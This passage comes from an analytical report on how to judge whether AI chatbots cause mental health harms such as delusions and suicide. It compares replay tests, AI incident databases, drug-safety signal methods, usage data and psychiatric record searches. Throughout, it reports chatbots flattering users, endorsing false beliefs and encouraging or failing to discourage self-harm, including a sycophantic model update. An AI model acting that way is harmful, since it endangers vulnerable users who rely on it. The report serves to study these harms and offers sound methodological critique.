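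They would not show that the reply changed what Paul did. He might have decided a week earlier to stop lithium, and the table would look the same. A rechallenge tests how the patient responds, whereas a replay tests only how the chatbot responds, so a replay should score no points on the Naranjo scale's rechallenge question. It is closer to testing a stored sample from a suspect batch of tablets, which can show that the batch was contaminated but not that it made a particular patient ill.

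A low rate would not clear the chatbot either. If only 2 of the 200 runs had produced a dangerous reply, Paul's log would still contain one. He would have been unlucky, and about 1,000 dangerous replies could be expected in 100,000 similar conversations.

Replaying a whole conversation is harder than replaying one reply. If the newer version tells Paul to ring his doctor, his next recorded message no longer makes sense, because he wrote it in response to a different reply. Investigators can instead keep the original history and test each reply separately, as in the table. But the newer version then has to continue from weeks of praise that it might never have written, so the test may underestimate how much better it would have done from the start.

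Another solution is to let a language model play the user. MIT Media Lab's *The chatbot delusion crisis* describes simulations based on 18 publicly reported cases. McGill University describes a test in which London-based researchers put the same 16 delusional scenarios, each 12 turns long, to eight models. Some models protected users better than others. Such tests are useful for comparing chatbots but are poor evidence about one patient, because a model generates the simulated user's reactions. Clinicians in the study by Bentley and colleagues found the way the simulated users communicated only "somewhat realistic".

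### Retired models, missing memory and privacy

Investigators can replay a conversation only if they know which model produced it and that model is still available. OpenAI reversed the sycophantic GPT-4o update, as Fortune (2025) reported, so outsiders can no longer test that version. In the study of 19 users, the researchers could not estimate which model nine of the users had used. The doctors in the bromide case tested a similar model, GPT-3.5. Such a test is better than nothing, but the result applies only to the model tested.

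A transcript may also omit part of what the model received, such as stored memories, the user's standing instructions or OpenAI's hidden instructions. If Paul's chatbot had stored a note that he disliked caution, replaying the conversation without the note could make a reply seem rare when it was typical with the note. Ezell and colleagues therefore ask developers to keep complete inputs and outputs, along with the chatbot's exact version and settings.

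Companies often keep such records only briefly. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its rules. Michael Lines needed six months before he was ready to look at his logs. Under a 30-day rule, a company could delete its technical records long before a user like him complained.

Keeping everything for longer would create privacy risks, because these conversations describe illnesses, sexual fantasies and relatives who never agreed to have their details shared. Removing private details can also spoil a replay. The Human Line Project removed identifiers from its members' logs before passing them to researchers, which is sensible for counting themes. But if someone deleted Paul's diagnosis from his transcript, the replay would give the model different information from the original conversation.

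The best compromise is probably for companies to keep full records for a short time and, once a serious report arrives, to preserve them and the model version for longer. Drug makers already keep samples of each batch for later testing. Ezell and colleagues also suggest secure programmes that give outside investigators access to a company's systems. With the user's consent, an investigator could then run the replay on those systems. The transcript would stay private, and the company would not have to judge its own product.

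## What AI incident databases record, and why they seldom show cause

Few people can see a full transcript of someone else's chatbot conversation or replay it, so researchers counting chatbot harms often use public databases of AI incidents, which draw mostly on news reports. Three large ones are the AI Incident Database (AIID), the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository. These databases are useful for finding cases, but their entries seldom contain the information a doctor would need to judge whether the AI system caused the harm.

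### How the databases find and merge incidents

The AIID relies on people who send in news articles, court filings and other published documents. An editor decides whether each document describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. By mid-2026 the database held 1,460 incidents, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, and 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of the submissions. Most contributors submit what they happen to read, so the reading habits of a small group strongly affect what the database contains.

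The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to attach a later lawsuit or investigation to the original incident instead of opening a new one. Editors do this by hand, so Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) tested software that suggests the most similar existing incidents in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*. Even when reports are linked correctly, the number of people harmed can remain unclear. In one of that paper's examples, a robot punctured a can of bear repellent in an Amazon warehouse. The incident's description gives the number of workers who went to hospital (24), while the headline of one linked report gives the number who needed treatment (54).

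The OECD monitor relies on software, as the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains. A news service first groups articles about the same event. Two language models then sort the groups into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, and a third checks whether a new event belongs with any of the ten most similar entries. The monitor collects articles for four days after an event, and later articles are likely to become a separate entry. This works for a car crash, but news of a suicide linked to a chatbot may come out months later, when the family sues, and again at each stage of the case.

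Like the AIID, the AIAAIC Repository accepts submissions from the public. It overlaps with the other two databases, so Allmendinger and colleagues had to merge records before they could analyse them. They also screened every OECD record for whether harm had occurred and whether an AI system had contributed to it. Of their final 9,001 incidents, 6,129 came from the OECD monitor. The monitor had listed 9,218 incidents a few months earlier, so about a third of its entries did not remain as separate incidents in the final set.

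All three databases miss any harm that nobody has publicly blamed on AI. If a man is hospitalized with mania and his doctors never ask about chatbots, none of them will include his case. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* also rates sudden, dramatic harm to English speakers as much more likely to appear than slow harm, such as growing dependence on a companion app. An OECD analysis of the monitor's data therefore describes the trends as patterns of media coverage.

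### "Implicated" and "leads to"

The three databases use different wording for the link between an AI system and a harm.

| Database | Wording on cause | Harm that nearly happened or could happen |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | An AI system is "implicated" in an alleged harm | Near harm counts as an incident; other potential harm is an "issue" |
| OECD monitor | An AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm | Counts separately, as a hazard |
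| AIAAIC | An event "causes or potentially causes harm" | Counts as an incident |

AIAAIC's definition, as Sidhu and colleagues quote it, covers the link between the event and the harm but includes no test for the AI system's role in the event. It also requires the event to be sudden and to become public. A delusion that grows over three months of private conversation is not sudden, and it stays private at least until someone sues or talks to a journalist.

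Atherton and McGregor give "implicated" a fairly demanding meaning, though it sounds like the weakest claim of the three. An editor should ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. On the medical scales, it was only "possible" that ChatGPT contributed to Ms A's psychosis or led a man to eat bromide, so a strict editor could leave both cases out. In practice, editors apply the test to what a source alleges, and according to the guide, the database does not adjudicate the facts. An AIID entry therefore resembles a "suspected adverse reaction", because it records that somebody has publicly blamed an AI system and an editor found the account plausible enough to include.

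The OECD's wording is stronger. Read strictly, it would exclude a case until somebody had established that the AI system led to the harm. CSET's "direct link" creates the same problem. The monitor's language models apply the OECD's wording to news articles, which can produce a firm statement of cause that nobody has checked.

Two database entries describe the same death with different levels of certainty about ChatGPT's role. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of using the chatbot. The title of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1192* says that he "allegedly" received guidance from ChatGPT, and the description repeatedly uses "reportedly". The OECD's *ChatGPT Linked to Teen Suicide Prompts Calls for AI Safeguards in California* (2026) says that his use of ChatGPT "directly led to" his suicide. The OECD does not verify the information in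 its monitor, so its firmer wording does not mean it had stronger evidence. Its entry is dated April 2026 because it covers his mother's campaign for new laws, so counting entries by date would put his death in the wrong year.

None of the databases has a proper category for a harm that certainly happened but whose cause is uncertain, which medicine calls an adverse event. OECD hazards don't cover such harms because they have not yet led to harm, and an AIID "issue" is a harm that has not yet occurred or been detected. Atherton and McGregor say that editors may need to reclassify or remove a record if later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved. A drug regulator would normally keep such a report so that analysts could still count it if similar ones arrived.

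### The OECD's 29 reporting criteria

The OECD has also designed a standard form that governments could use to collect reports directly. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, started with 88 possible items from four existing schemes, including the AIID and a portal for product recalls. They kept ten that appeared in at least three schemes and added 19 others they considered essential.

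Only seven of the 29 are compulsory: a title, a description, the submitter's details, supporting material, the severity, the type of harm, and how the AI system is related to the incident. For the last one, the submitter ticks one or more options from a list. The chatbot examples in this table are illustrations.

| Option | What it means | A chatbot case that might fit |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cause | A malfunction or wrong output is the main reason for the incident | A chatbot gives ten times the correct dose and the patient takes it |
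| Contributing factor | The system played a secondary role | A chatbot encourages a belief that the user already half holds |
| Failure to act | The system missed something it should have handled | A user describes a suicide plan and the chatbot changes the subject |
| Overreliance or intentional misuse | The user depended on it too much or misused it | A user asks only the chatbot whether to stop lithium |
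| Human error | A developer, operator or user made a mistake | A patient misreads a correct dose |
| Failure to comply with the law | The system worked as intended but broke the law | A companion app mishandles health data |

It is useful to distinguish a direct cause from a contributing factor, because chatbots will more often be contributing factors, and a form that offered only "caused" or "did not cause" would push people towards one extreme. But the options cover only how the AI system was involved, not whether it was. People can report that the link is uncertain or may be a coincidence only by writing it under "other". Some options also assign blame. After the same death, a mother might tick "direct cause" and the company might tick "overreliance", and an assessor could not judge from either answer how strong the evidence was.

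The OECD form's choice of compulsory fields is a more serious weakness. Submitters must give a view on cause but may leave out the date, the product's name and version, and who was affected. Drug reporting requires a patient and a suspect product but no opinion about the cause. The OECD's form would work better for health harms if it made the view on cause optional and the other details compulsory, and added a rating of certainty, such as the WHO-UMC categories.

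One optional field, "steps to reproduce the incident", is better than anything on a drug form because it could hold the messages an investigator needs to replay the conversation. But the OECD is still developing the process for public submissions. For now, language models fill in many of the criteria from up to three news articles per event.

### One entry beside a drug safety report

The AIID's entry on Adam Raine names both the person and the model, as the database's better records typically do. This table compares the entry with a well-completed drug safety report.

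| What an assessor needs | Drug safety report | AIID entry |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable patient | Age, sex and medical history | Named; aged 16 |
| Product version | Name, strength and batch number | GPT-4o; no field for the particular update |
| Dates | Start and end of treatment, and first symptom | 11 April 2025 |
| Dose | Milligrams a day | Used "extensively" for months |
| Outcome after stopping | Whether the symptom faded, and whether it returned on restarting | No field; cannot apply after a death |
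| Other causes | Other illnesses and medicines | No field |
| Reporter | A patient, relative or clinician whom staff can contact | Nine published reports |

The lack of a field for other causes matters most, because the Naranjo scale's question about them can move the score by 3 points. To answer it, an assessor would want to know about earlier depression, medicines, losses and trouble at school. The missing dose matters least, because it affects only one point on the scale.

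The dates are almost as important. The AI Incident Database's *Adam Raine* page lists a single date for the incident. Tuquero (2025) reports that Raine began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, about seven months before he died, so journalism can sometimes show when exposure began. An assessor would also need to know when his suicidal thoughts began. If they began before he used the chatbot, it could not have started them, though it could have made them worse.

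Using the entry alone, an assessor could give 1 point because the death is certain, and between −1 and 2 for timing. Every other answer is unknown or does not apply, so the total is between 0 and 3, or "doubtful" to "possible". On the WHO-UMC system, "conditional" would be the fairest category as long as a lawsuit might still bring out medical records. Someone with the full transcripts and his medical history might reach a much firmer judgement in either direction.

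The missing update could also mislead readers who see the name GPT-4o into connecting this death with OpenAI's sycophantic update. That update was not responsible, because Ezell and colleagues date it to 25 April 2025, two weeks after he died. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers that a model can change while its name stays the same.

A drug safety officer who finds a gap in a report can call the doctor who sent it, but an AIID editor works from published documents and has no right to anyone's medical records or chat logs. Companies seldom volunteer this information. Ezell and colleagues point out that reporting to the current databases is voluntary, so entries usually lack sensitive material about the system, such as the reasoning a model wrote before it answered. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents with US securities filings and found that the companies involved had reported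 fewer than 2% of them there.

One advantage of the AIID over drug databases is that it keeps the full text of its sources. A court complaint can quote pages of conversation, while a drug report may be a few lines long. The AIID could make much better use of this material by adding fields for first use, first symptom, earlier illness and what happened after the person stopped using the chatbot, with "not stated" as a permitted answer. Editors would still have to mark which facts came only from one side of a lawsuit.

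### A search for chatbots and self-harm

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes researchers' attempt to count cases with these databases. They wanted to know how many conversations with US users in 2024 and in 2025 involved a chatbot encouraging suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failing to discourage them. A language model searched the AIID for matching entries and estimated how many harmful conversations each one covered. The OECD monitor allows downloads of only 100 results at a time, so the researchers combined several batches, then removed duplicates and general stories by hand.

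| What they counted | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AIID, matching entries | 2 | 12 |
| AIID, entries about individual people | 2 | 6 |
| AIID, estimated harm count | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| OECD monitor, matching entries | 8 | 77 |
| OECD monitor, individual cases after cleaning | 1 | 3 |

Depending on the row, the harm increased by a factor of 3, 6, almost 10 or at least 5,000. The threefold increase is the most believable, but a rise from one case to three could easily be chance.

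The large harm count comes almost entirely from two of the AIID's 12 entries for 2025, both composite stories that cover many people or products at once. One was based on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. Those users were at risk before ChatGPT replied, and the statement does not establish that it answered all of them badly. The other counted chatbot characters on several platforms that seemed designed to promote harms, including suicide, but did not count conversations with them. The remaining entries that did not concern an individual were a third composite story and three safety tests. Under the AIID's current guide, a bad answer given only in a test would normally count as an issue rather than an incident.

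News stories about "AI psychosis" present the same difficulty. The AIID holds a copy of Futurism's *Doctors Say AI Use Is Almost Certainly Linked to Developing Psychosis* (2025), which mentions a psychiatrist's twelve hospitalised patients, at least eight deaths linked to ChatGPT and about half a million users a week having worrying conversations. It also describes a woman who is evidently Ms A. Software used to extract the number of people harmed from this article could reasonably return 1, 8, 12 or 500,000. If the database also held a separate entry for Ms A, it would count her twice. Despite its headline, the article reports that psychiatrists are wary of concluding that chatbots cause psychosis.

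Cleaning the OECD monitor's data reduced 77 entries to three cases, an even more striking fall. A plot of the raw entries would have shown a steep curve made up mostly of repeated coverage, lawsuits and general articles about risk. The cleaned figure is probably far too low, since it covers only deaths and injuries that reached the press. The researchers therefore treat the database counts as a minimum and use other data for their main estimate.

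### How drug databases find signals in poor reports

Drug databases have many of the same faults. Their reports record suspicions, a patient and a doctor may both report the same event, and the number of reports jumps after press coverage. Most reports also contain too little detail to show cause, as the low Naranjo ratings in Lopez and colleagues' study suggest. It would be unfair to criticise AI databases for failing to prove causation in single cases when drug databases seldom do so either.

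Drug regulators nevertheless find real problems in these reports by using disproportionality analysis. They check whether an event makes up a larger share of the reports about one product than of the reports about other products. The simplest measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR).

A hypothetical database holds 1,000 chatbot reports, each about one person, and 200 of the reports concern Chatbot A.

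| | Delusion | Any other event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | *a* = 30 | *b* = 170 | 200 |
| All other chatbots | *c* = 40 | *d* = 760 | 800 |

The formula is:

PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] ÷ [*c* / (*c* + *d*)]

Delusions make up 30 of 200 reports about Chatbot A (15%) and 40 of 800 reports about the others (5%). The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 15% ÷ 5% = 3, with a 95% interval of about 1.9 to 4.7. Under a common rule, a PRR is a possible signal if it is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and a chi-squared value of 4 or more makes chance an unlikely explanation. Chi-squared here is about 25, so Chatbot A would meet all three conditions.

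The analyst does not need to know how many people use Chatbot A, because if it had ten times as many users, all its reports would tend to rise together and the 15% would stay about the same. The analyst also does not need proof that the chatbot caused any of the 30 delusions. If people wrongly blamed chatbots for delusions equally often whichever one they used, those mistakes would not by themselves make Chatbot A stand out.

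A PRR of 3 is a reason to read the 30 reports closely, check for duplicates and start assessing individual cases. It does not mean that users of Chatbot A are three times as likely to become deluded, because the PRR is a ratio of shares of reports, and those users might report fewer other problems.

Publicity can still distort the result when it concerns one product and one harm. If a newspaper runs a series about Chatbot A and delusions, and 30 more people report delusions, the PRR rises to 5.2 although the chatbot has not changed. Analysts can partly address this by checking whether the ratio was already high before the series appeared, but only if each report includes the date it arrived as well as the date of the event.

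### What AI databases would need

Current AI incident databases could not produce a table like this one. The first obstacle is what they count. For such a table, each record must describe one person, and composite stories must be kept in a separate collection. If software counted one composite story as 10,000 delusions linked to Chatbot A, the PRR in the invented example would rise to almost 20.

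Duplicates are a related problem. Drug safety staff look for them by comparing details such as the patient's age, the product and the dates. Atherton and McGregor ask editors to leave out the names of private individuals where a general description will do, which protects people who didn't choose to be in the database. Leaving names out also makes it hard to tell whether two entries describe the same person. A confidential case number and a few basic details, visible only to staff, would solve this.

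Every record would also need standard terms for the event and for the product and its version. The medical dictionaries can supply most of the event terms, but the product terms still need a shared list of chatbots. Without version numbers, an analyst might find that ChatGPT had an unremarkable proportional reporting ratio (PRR) over a whole year and miss a single update that had a high PRR for three weeks.

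Incident databases also need reports of minor problems. The PRR depends on *b* and *d*, the counts of reports of other events, and drug databases have plenty of these because people report nausea, rashes and headaches. The AIID deliberately excludes ordinary annoyance, and journalists rarely write about a user who slept badly for a week. If a database contains only deaths and delusions, delusions will make up a large share of the reports for every chatbot, and that share will mean very little. A scheme for finding signals should therefore accept minor and doubtful reports, and should not require anyone to show that AI was responsible before submitting one.

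The small number of relevant reports is also a problem. The AIID's 1,460 incidents include car crashes, deepfakes and wrongful arrests as well as chatbot harms, and the search for self-harm found only six entries about individual people in 2025. Once such entries are divided among several chatbots and their versions, any one version would rarely have even the minimum of three reports. A useful scheme would probably need thousands of reports a year.

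Even a large database of chatbot reports might not reveal a harm that all chatbots share. If delusions made up 15% of the reports about every chatbot, each chatbot's PRR for delusions would be 1 and no signal would appear. Drug analysts call a version of this problem masking, in which many reports about one product hide a signal for another.

The remedy is to compare chatbot reports with reports about other products, but medicines are a poor choice. Medicines also cause physical reactions such as rashes, so mental symptoms will make up a larger share of chatbot reports than of drug reports whether or not chatbots cause them. Social networks, video games and search engines would be a better comparison, because people also use them alone, late at night and sometimes for too long. If one reporting scheme covered all of these products with the same form, analysts could check whether delusions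 are unusually common in reports about chatbots.

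## Usage data, health records and the search for a rate

Even a strong signal in reports about chatbots would not show how many users become deluded. To get a rate, researchers have to divide the number of harms by the exposure, which is the number of people or conversations in which the harm could have occurred. They then have to compare that rate with the background rate, which is how often the same harm occurs among similar people who don't use chatbots. For example, twelve suicides in a year would be far above the background rate among a thousand users but far below it among a hundred million.

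### Expected suicides among ChatGPT users

Vaccine safety staff make this comparison with an observed-versus-expected analysis. They multiply the number of people vaccinated by the background rate of an illness and by the length of time in which a reaction would be plausible. Suppose ten million people receive a vaccine, the illness normally strikes 2 people in 100,000 each year, and staff look at the six weeks after the injection:

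10,000,000 × 2/100,000 × 6/52 ≈ 23 cases

If doctors report 25 cases, the vaccine need not have caused any of them. If they report 90, staff should investigate urgently.

The same calculation works for ChatGPT. OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. The World Health Organization estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or about 9 in every 100,000:

1,200,000,000 × 9/100,000 = 108,000 deaths a year

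If ChatGPT had no effect on anyone, about 2,100 of its users would still die by suicide every week.

This figure assumes that each account is one person, that the same people use ChatGPT all year, and that they die by suicide at the same rate as the world's population. The last assumption is the weakest, because users differ from the world's population in age and country, and suicide rates vary widely with both. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) describes OpenAI usage data broken down by country, age and sex. An analyst who had the number of users in each group could apply that group's suicide rate. For now, any figure from 70,000 to 150,000 seems defensible.

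At this scale, a person's use of ChatGPT in the week before their suicide is very weak evidence that ChatGPT contributed, because coincidence alone would produce thousands of such cases a month.

The calculation doesn't rule out harm from ChatGPT either. If the chatbot raised its users' suicide rate by 1%, it would cause about 1,080 extra deaths a year. Random variation in a total of 108,000 is only about 330 (its square root), so an analyst who had counted every death and knew the exact background rate could detect the increase. But if the true background rate were 8.9 per 100,000 instead of 9, the expected total would fall by 1,200, which is more than the 1,080 extra deaths.

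Nobody has the observed count. Dividing a few dozen publicised deaths by the 108,000 expected gives a ratio close to zero, which would imply that ChatGPT prevents nearly all suicides among its users. The ratio is so low because hardly anyone records whether a person who died had been using a chatbot. Even a complete count would give only the net effect, as in the trials of apps.

### What OpenAI's classifiers count

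Companies can see what people type, which gives them a different kind of numerator for calculating a rate. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated, as percentages, how often three kinds of warning sign appear. The technology newsletter Platformer converted these into numbers of people, using the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Number of people |
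|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including implicit signs | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs, and none covers harm through advice. Rijo reports that practical advice is now the largest category of ChatGPT requests, at 28.1%, but it is far too broad to serve as the measure of exposure for medical harm.

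OpenAI's detection system flags text that looks like a sign of suicidal planning. It does not diagnose the user, and it has no information about what they did afterwards or whether ChatGPT affected their state of mind.

False positives are a serious problem when measuring rare events, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose that 625 in every million users are planning suicide in a given week, and that a classifier catches 80% of them, or 500 people. If it also wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else, that adds about 1,000 people. The classifier would then flag about 1,500 users in a million, or 0.15%, and two-thirds of them would not be planning suicide. These error rates are invented, and OpenAI did not publish the real ones with its figures.

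Classifiers also miss people at risk. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that its content-blocking classifier sometimes underestimates severity, and OpenAI has also said that signs of risk can be subtle and spread over many messages. There is some outside evidence of missed cases too. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report citing Reuters, the non-profit group Common Sense Media set up more than a dozen test accounts as teenagers' and used them for conversations about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. None of the accounts promptly triggered an alert to the parents. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to activate after a parent and teenager link their accounts, so most of the tests may have finished too early.

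The 0.15% is a weekly figure, which makes it hard to compare with ordinary health statistics. The share over a year could be anywhere from 0.15%, if the classifier flagged the same people every week, to 52 times that, or 7.8%, if it flagged entirely different people each week. Alongside OpenAI's figures, Platformer cites a survey finding that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. That is a yearly figure for one age group, and it covers thoughts as well as plans, so comparing the two numbers can't show whether ChatGPT users are more suicidal than other people.

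The 0.15% figure allows a narrower expected count. If the share has not changed, about 1.8 million people now have such a conversation each week. If their risk of suicide is ten times the average, which may well be too low, about 31 of them would die by suicide in the following week, or 1,600 a year, even if ChatGPT's replies made no difference. More than a thousand families a year could therefore find suicidal messages to ChatGPT from the last week of a relative's life, without the chatbot having changed the outcome. ChatGPT's replies are much better evidence of whether it contributed to a death than the fact that the conversation took place.

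Later company data are limited. In October 2026 OpenAI published its first report on teenagers, who use ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average. Fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to 凤凰网. The second figure is more useful because the best-known cases of harm involved very long sessions, but converting it to a number of people requires the total number of teenage users. OpenAI also said that nearly half of teenagers who saw a reminder to take a break stopped within five minutes, but it is impossible to tell whether the reminder made a difference without knowing how many would have stopped anyway.

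### An estimate of bad replies per conversation

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* uses OpenAI's percentages to estimate a trend. For US conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, the researchers built their main estimate from usage data:

1. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and 850 million in December 2025. The researchers filled in missing months with straight lines.
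2. About 18% of users were in the US. Scaling up by ChatGPT's share of web traffic gave the weekly US users of all chatbots, which rose from 34 million to 243 million.
3. Applying OpenAI's 0.15% gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
4. OpenAI's tests suggested that about 60% of replies in such conversations were undesired until July 2025, then 20% for two months, then 8%. This gave 2.4 million conversations with a bad reply in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

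The rate of bad replies per conversation therefore fell from 0.60 (2.4/4) to 0.33 (4/12), even though the number of bad replies rose. The framework's term for this combination is "mitigating".

To allow for error, the researchers assumed that the harm totals could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and the exposure totals by a factor of 1.5, then drew random values from those ranges many times. The weighted results were 58.6% "mitigating", 31.6% "unclassifiable" and 9.8% "escalating", meaning a rising rate. The 58.6% depends on error factors that the researchers describe as rough estimates. The method also draws harm and exposure independently, although the harm figure was calculated from the exposure figure. A mistake in the number of users would therefore affect both figures without changing the rate.

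This estimate of American users is probably too high. Eighteen per cent of 850 million is 153 million Americans using ChatGPT every week. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, cites surveys in which about half of American adults and 64% of teenagers used chatbots, or roughly 150 million people. That total covers all chatbots and includes people who use them less than weekly. The figure of 12 million conversations may therefore be too high, but the 0.33 would be the same with half as many users.

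The rate depends almost entirely on the test scores in the fourth step, which are a poor basis for it. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The true share of bad replies in 2024 was probably well below 60%. The fall in that share is more believable than its level, because OpenAI also estimated that failures to follow its guidelines had dropped by 65% in real conversations about self-harm after its latest update. Clinicians found a smaller improvement than the automated tests did. They judged that the new GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, which would reduce 60% to 29% rather than 8%. They agreed with one another on 71–77% of replies.

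The estimate also treats every chatbot as if it were ChatGPT. Google had released no comparable figures for Gemini by May 2026, and ChatGPT's share of users was shrinking. The table includes a test of this assumption in which other chatbots have 35% of users in 2025 and give bad replies 60% of the time in both years.

| Assumption about other chatbots | Rate in 2024 | Rate in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
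| They improved as ChatGPT did | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| They did not improve | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| They did not improve, and their users were five times as likely to discuss suicide | 0.60 | 0.53 |

The rate falls in every row. In the second scenario, other chatbots could not have reversed the fall even by replying badly in every such conversation. In the third, a rise in their share of bad replies from 60% to 70% would have been enough to reverse it. That scenario is unlikely for Gemini, but it could be more realistic for companion apps such as Character.AI, which had 45 million monthly users in 2025 and is popular with teenagers. An average across all chatbots could easily hide a worsening problem in those apps.

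The estimate counts bad replies, most of which injure nobody. About 49,000 people die by suicide in the US each year. Even if each had received one of the 4 million bad replies, more than 98% of those replies would not have preceded a death. The estimate also counts failing to discourage self-harm the same as encouraging it. Like the test results for individual chatbots, it measures hazard, so a fall from 0.60 to 0.33 does not mean that fewer people were hurt.

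### Searches of psychiatric records

Unlike usage data, health records describe patients whom clinicians have examined, but they seldom mention chatbots. Two research teams have searched these records on a large scale.

Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of records from nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in one region of Denmark. Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, adds that the researchers searched more than ten million notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings supplied by ChatGPT. Two researchers then read all 181 matching notes.

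The second study, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), searched the records of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee and included only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder.

| | Denmark | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Patients searched | Nearly 54,000 | 215,712 |
| Period | September 2022 to June 2025 | December 2022 to April 2026 |
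| Patients left for review | 126 | 73 |
| Patients with apparent harm | 38 (0.07%) | 28 (0.013%) |
| Of these, worsened delusions or psychosis | 11 (0.02%) | 28 (0.013%) |

The Danish total is higher mainly because it covers more kinds of harm. It includes six patients who had worse suicidal thoughts or had asked about ways to injure themselves, and five who had used a chatbot to count calories obsessively. The last row is the fairer comparison, and the two studies' figures are reasonably close there.

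Neither percentage is a rate of harm among chatbot users, because both are calculated over all patients, including those who never used a chatbot, and count only patients whose clinician recorded chatbot use. In Denmark, 126 patients (0.2%) had notes that mentioned a chatbot. *From Needs Assessment to Pre-Trial Specification* surveyed 511 psychiatric outpatients in Hong Kong and found that 66.2% had used a general chatbot for emotional concerns. Even if Danish patients had been a tenth as likely to use one this way, about 3,600 of them would have done so, nearly thirty times the number whose notes mentioned a chatbot.

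Dividing 38 by the 126 patients whose records mention chatbot use gives 30%, which is too high because clinicians are more likely to note chatbot use when it seems to have caused trouble. The records also show that 32 of the Danish patients had used a chatbot in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness.

Bergson and colleagues write that their 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's estimates that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Even an exact match would be a coincidence, because these numbers measure different things. The 0.013% is the share of patients over more than three years whose psychosis a chatbot seemed to worsen. OpenAI's figures are the shares of users in one week, and of messages, that show possible signs of illness, whatever the cause.

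Of the 28 Vanderbilt patients whose psychosis seemed to get worse with chatbot use, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 psychotic patients whose chatbot use was neutral, such as looking up recipes. People in the early stage of psychosis may be especially vulnerable. But clinicians also take a much fuller history when a patient first becomes psychotic, so they may have asked these patients more about what happened beforehand.

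The raters put 18 of the 28 cases in a category for chatbots that amplified existing symptoms and only 3 in the one for new symptoms in previously healthy people, so first episodes do not mean that chatbots made healthy people ill. Twenty-four of the people had already had outpatient psychiatric treatment. Of the 28 interactions, 24 appeared in notes written after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, though growing chatbot use could again explain the timing.

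Both teams say that their studies do not establish cause. The OECD's incident database entry on the Danish study, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), nevertheless says that chatbot use "directly led to" worsening illness and suicides. Morrin plans a third search of records, this one in London (*Use of artificial intelligence chatbots among South London and Maudsley service users*), which will also depend on what clinicians write down.

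### Applying the Bradford Hill considerations

The Bradford Hill criteria are nine considerations that the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill did not intend as a checklist to score. The table applies them to the claim that chatbots cause or worsen delusions.

| Consideration | Question | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Is the harm much more common in exposed people? | Unknown; the record studies did not compare users with non-users |
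| Consistency | Do different researchers find it in different places? | Similar cases in several countries, though mostly from people looking for them |
| Specificity | Does the exposure lead to one particular harm? | No; delusions have many causes, and chatbots are blamed for many harms |
| Temporality | Did the exposure come first? | Often unclear |
| Gradient | Does more exposure bring more harm? | Many known cases involve heavy use, but illness can drive use |
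| Plausibility | Is there a believable mechanism? | Yes; chatbots often endorse false beliefs |
| Coherence | Does it fit other known facts? | Partly; a large effect should have raised rates of psychosis as use grew, which neither record study examined |
| Experiment | Does changing the exposure change the outcome? | Trials have mostly excluded people with psychosis |
| Analogy | Do similar exposures cause similar harm? | A person can take on the delusions of someone close to them |

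Consistency across studies is weaker than it looks. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found 119 relevant articles, but they include conceptual papers and tests of chatbot replies as well as studies of users. Many of the papers on psychosis also discuss the same few published cases.

Temporality, the requirement that a cause precede its effect, is the only consideration essential to a causal claim, and the best evidence on it comes from research on depression and anxiety. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a large study that followed young people over time and found that depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI, but not the reverse. This is consistent with distress leading to heavy use, although it is little evidence about delusions. The same review cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in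 which 14.7% said that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. That share is alarming, but it is based on their own accounts of what the chatbot wrote, and the survey did not establish whether they acted on it.

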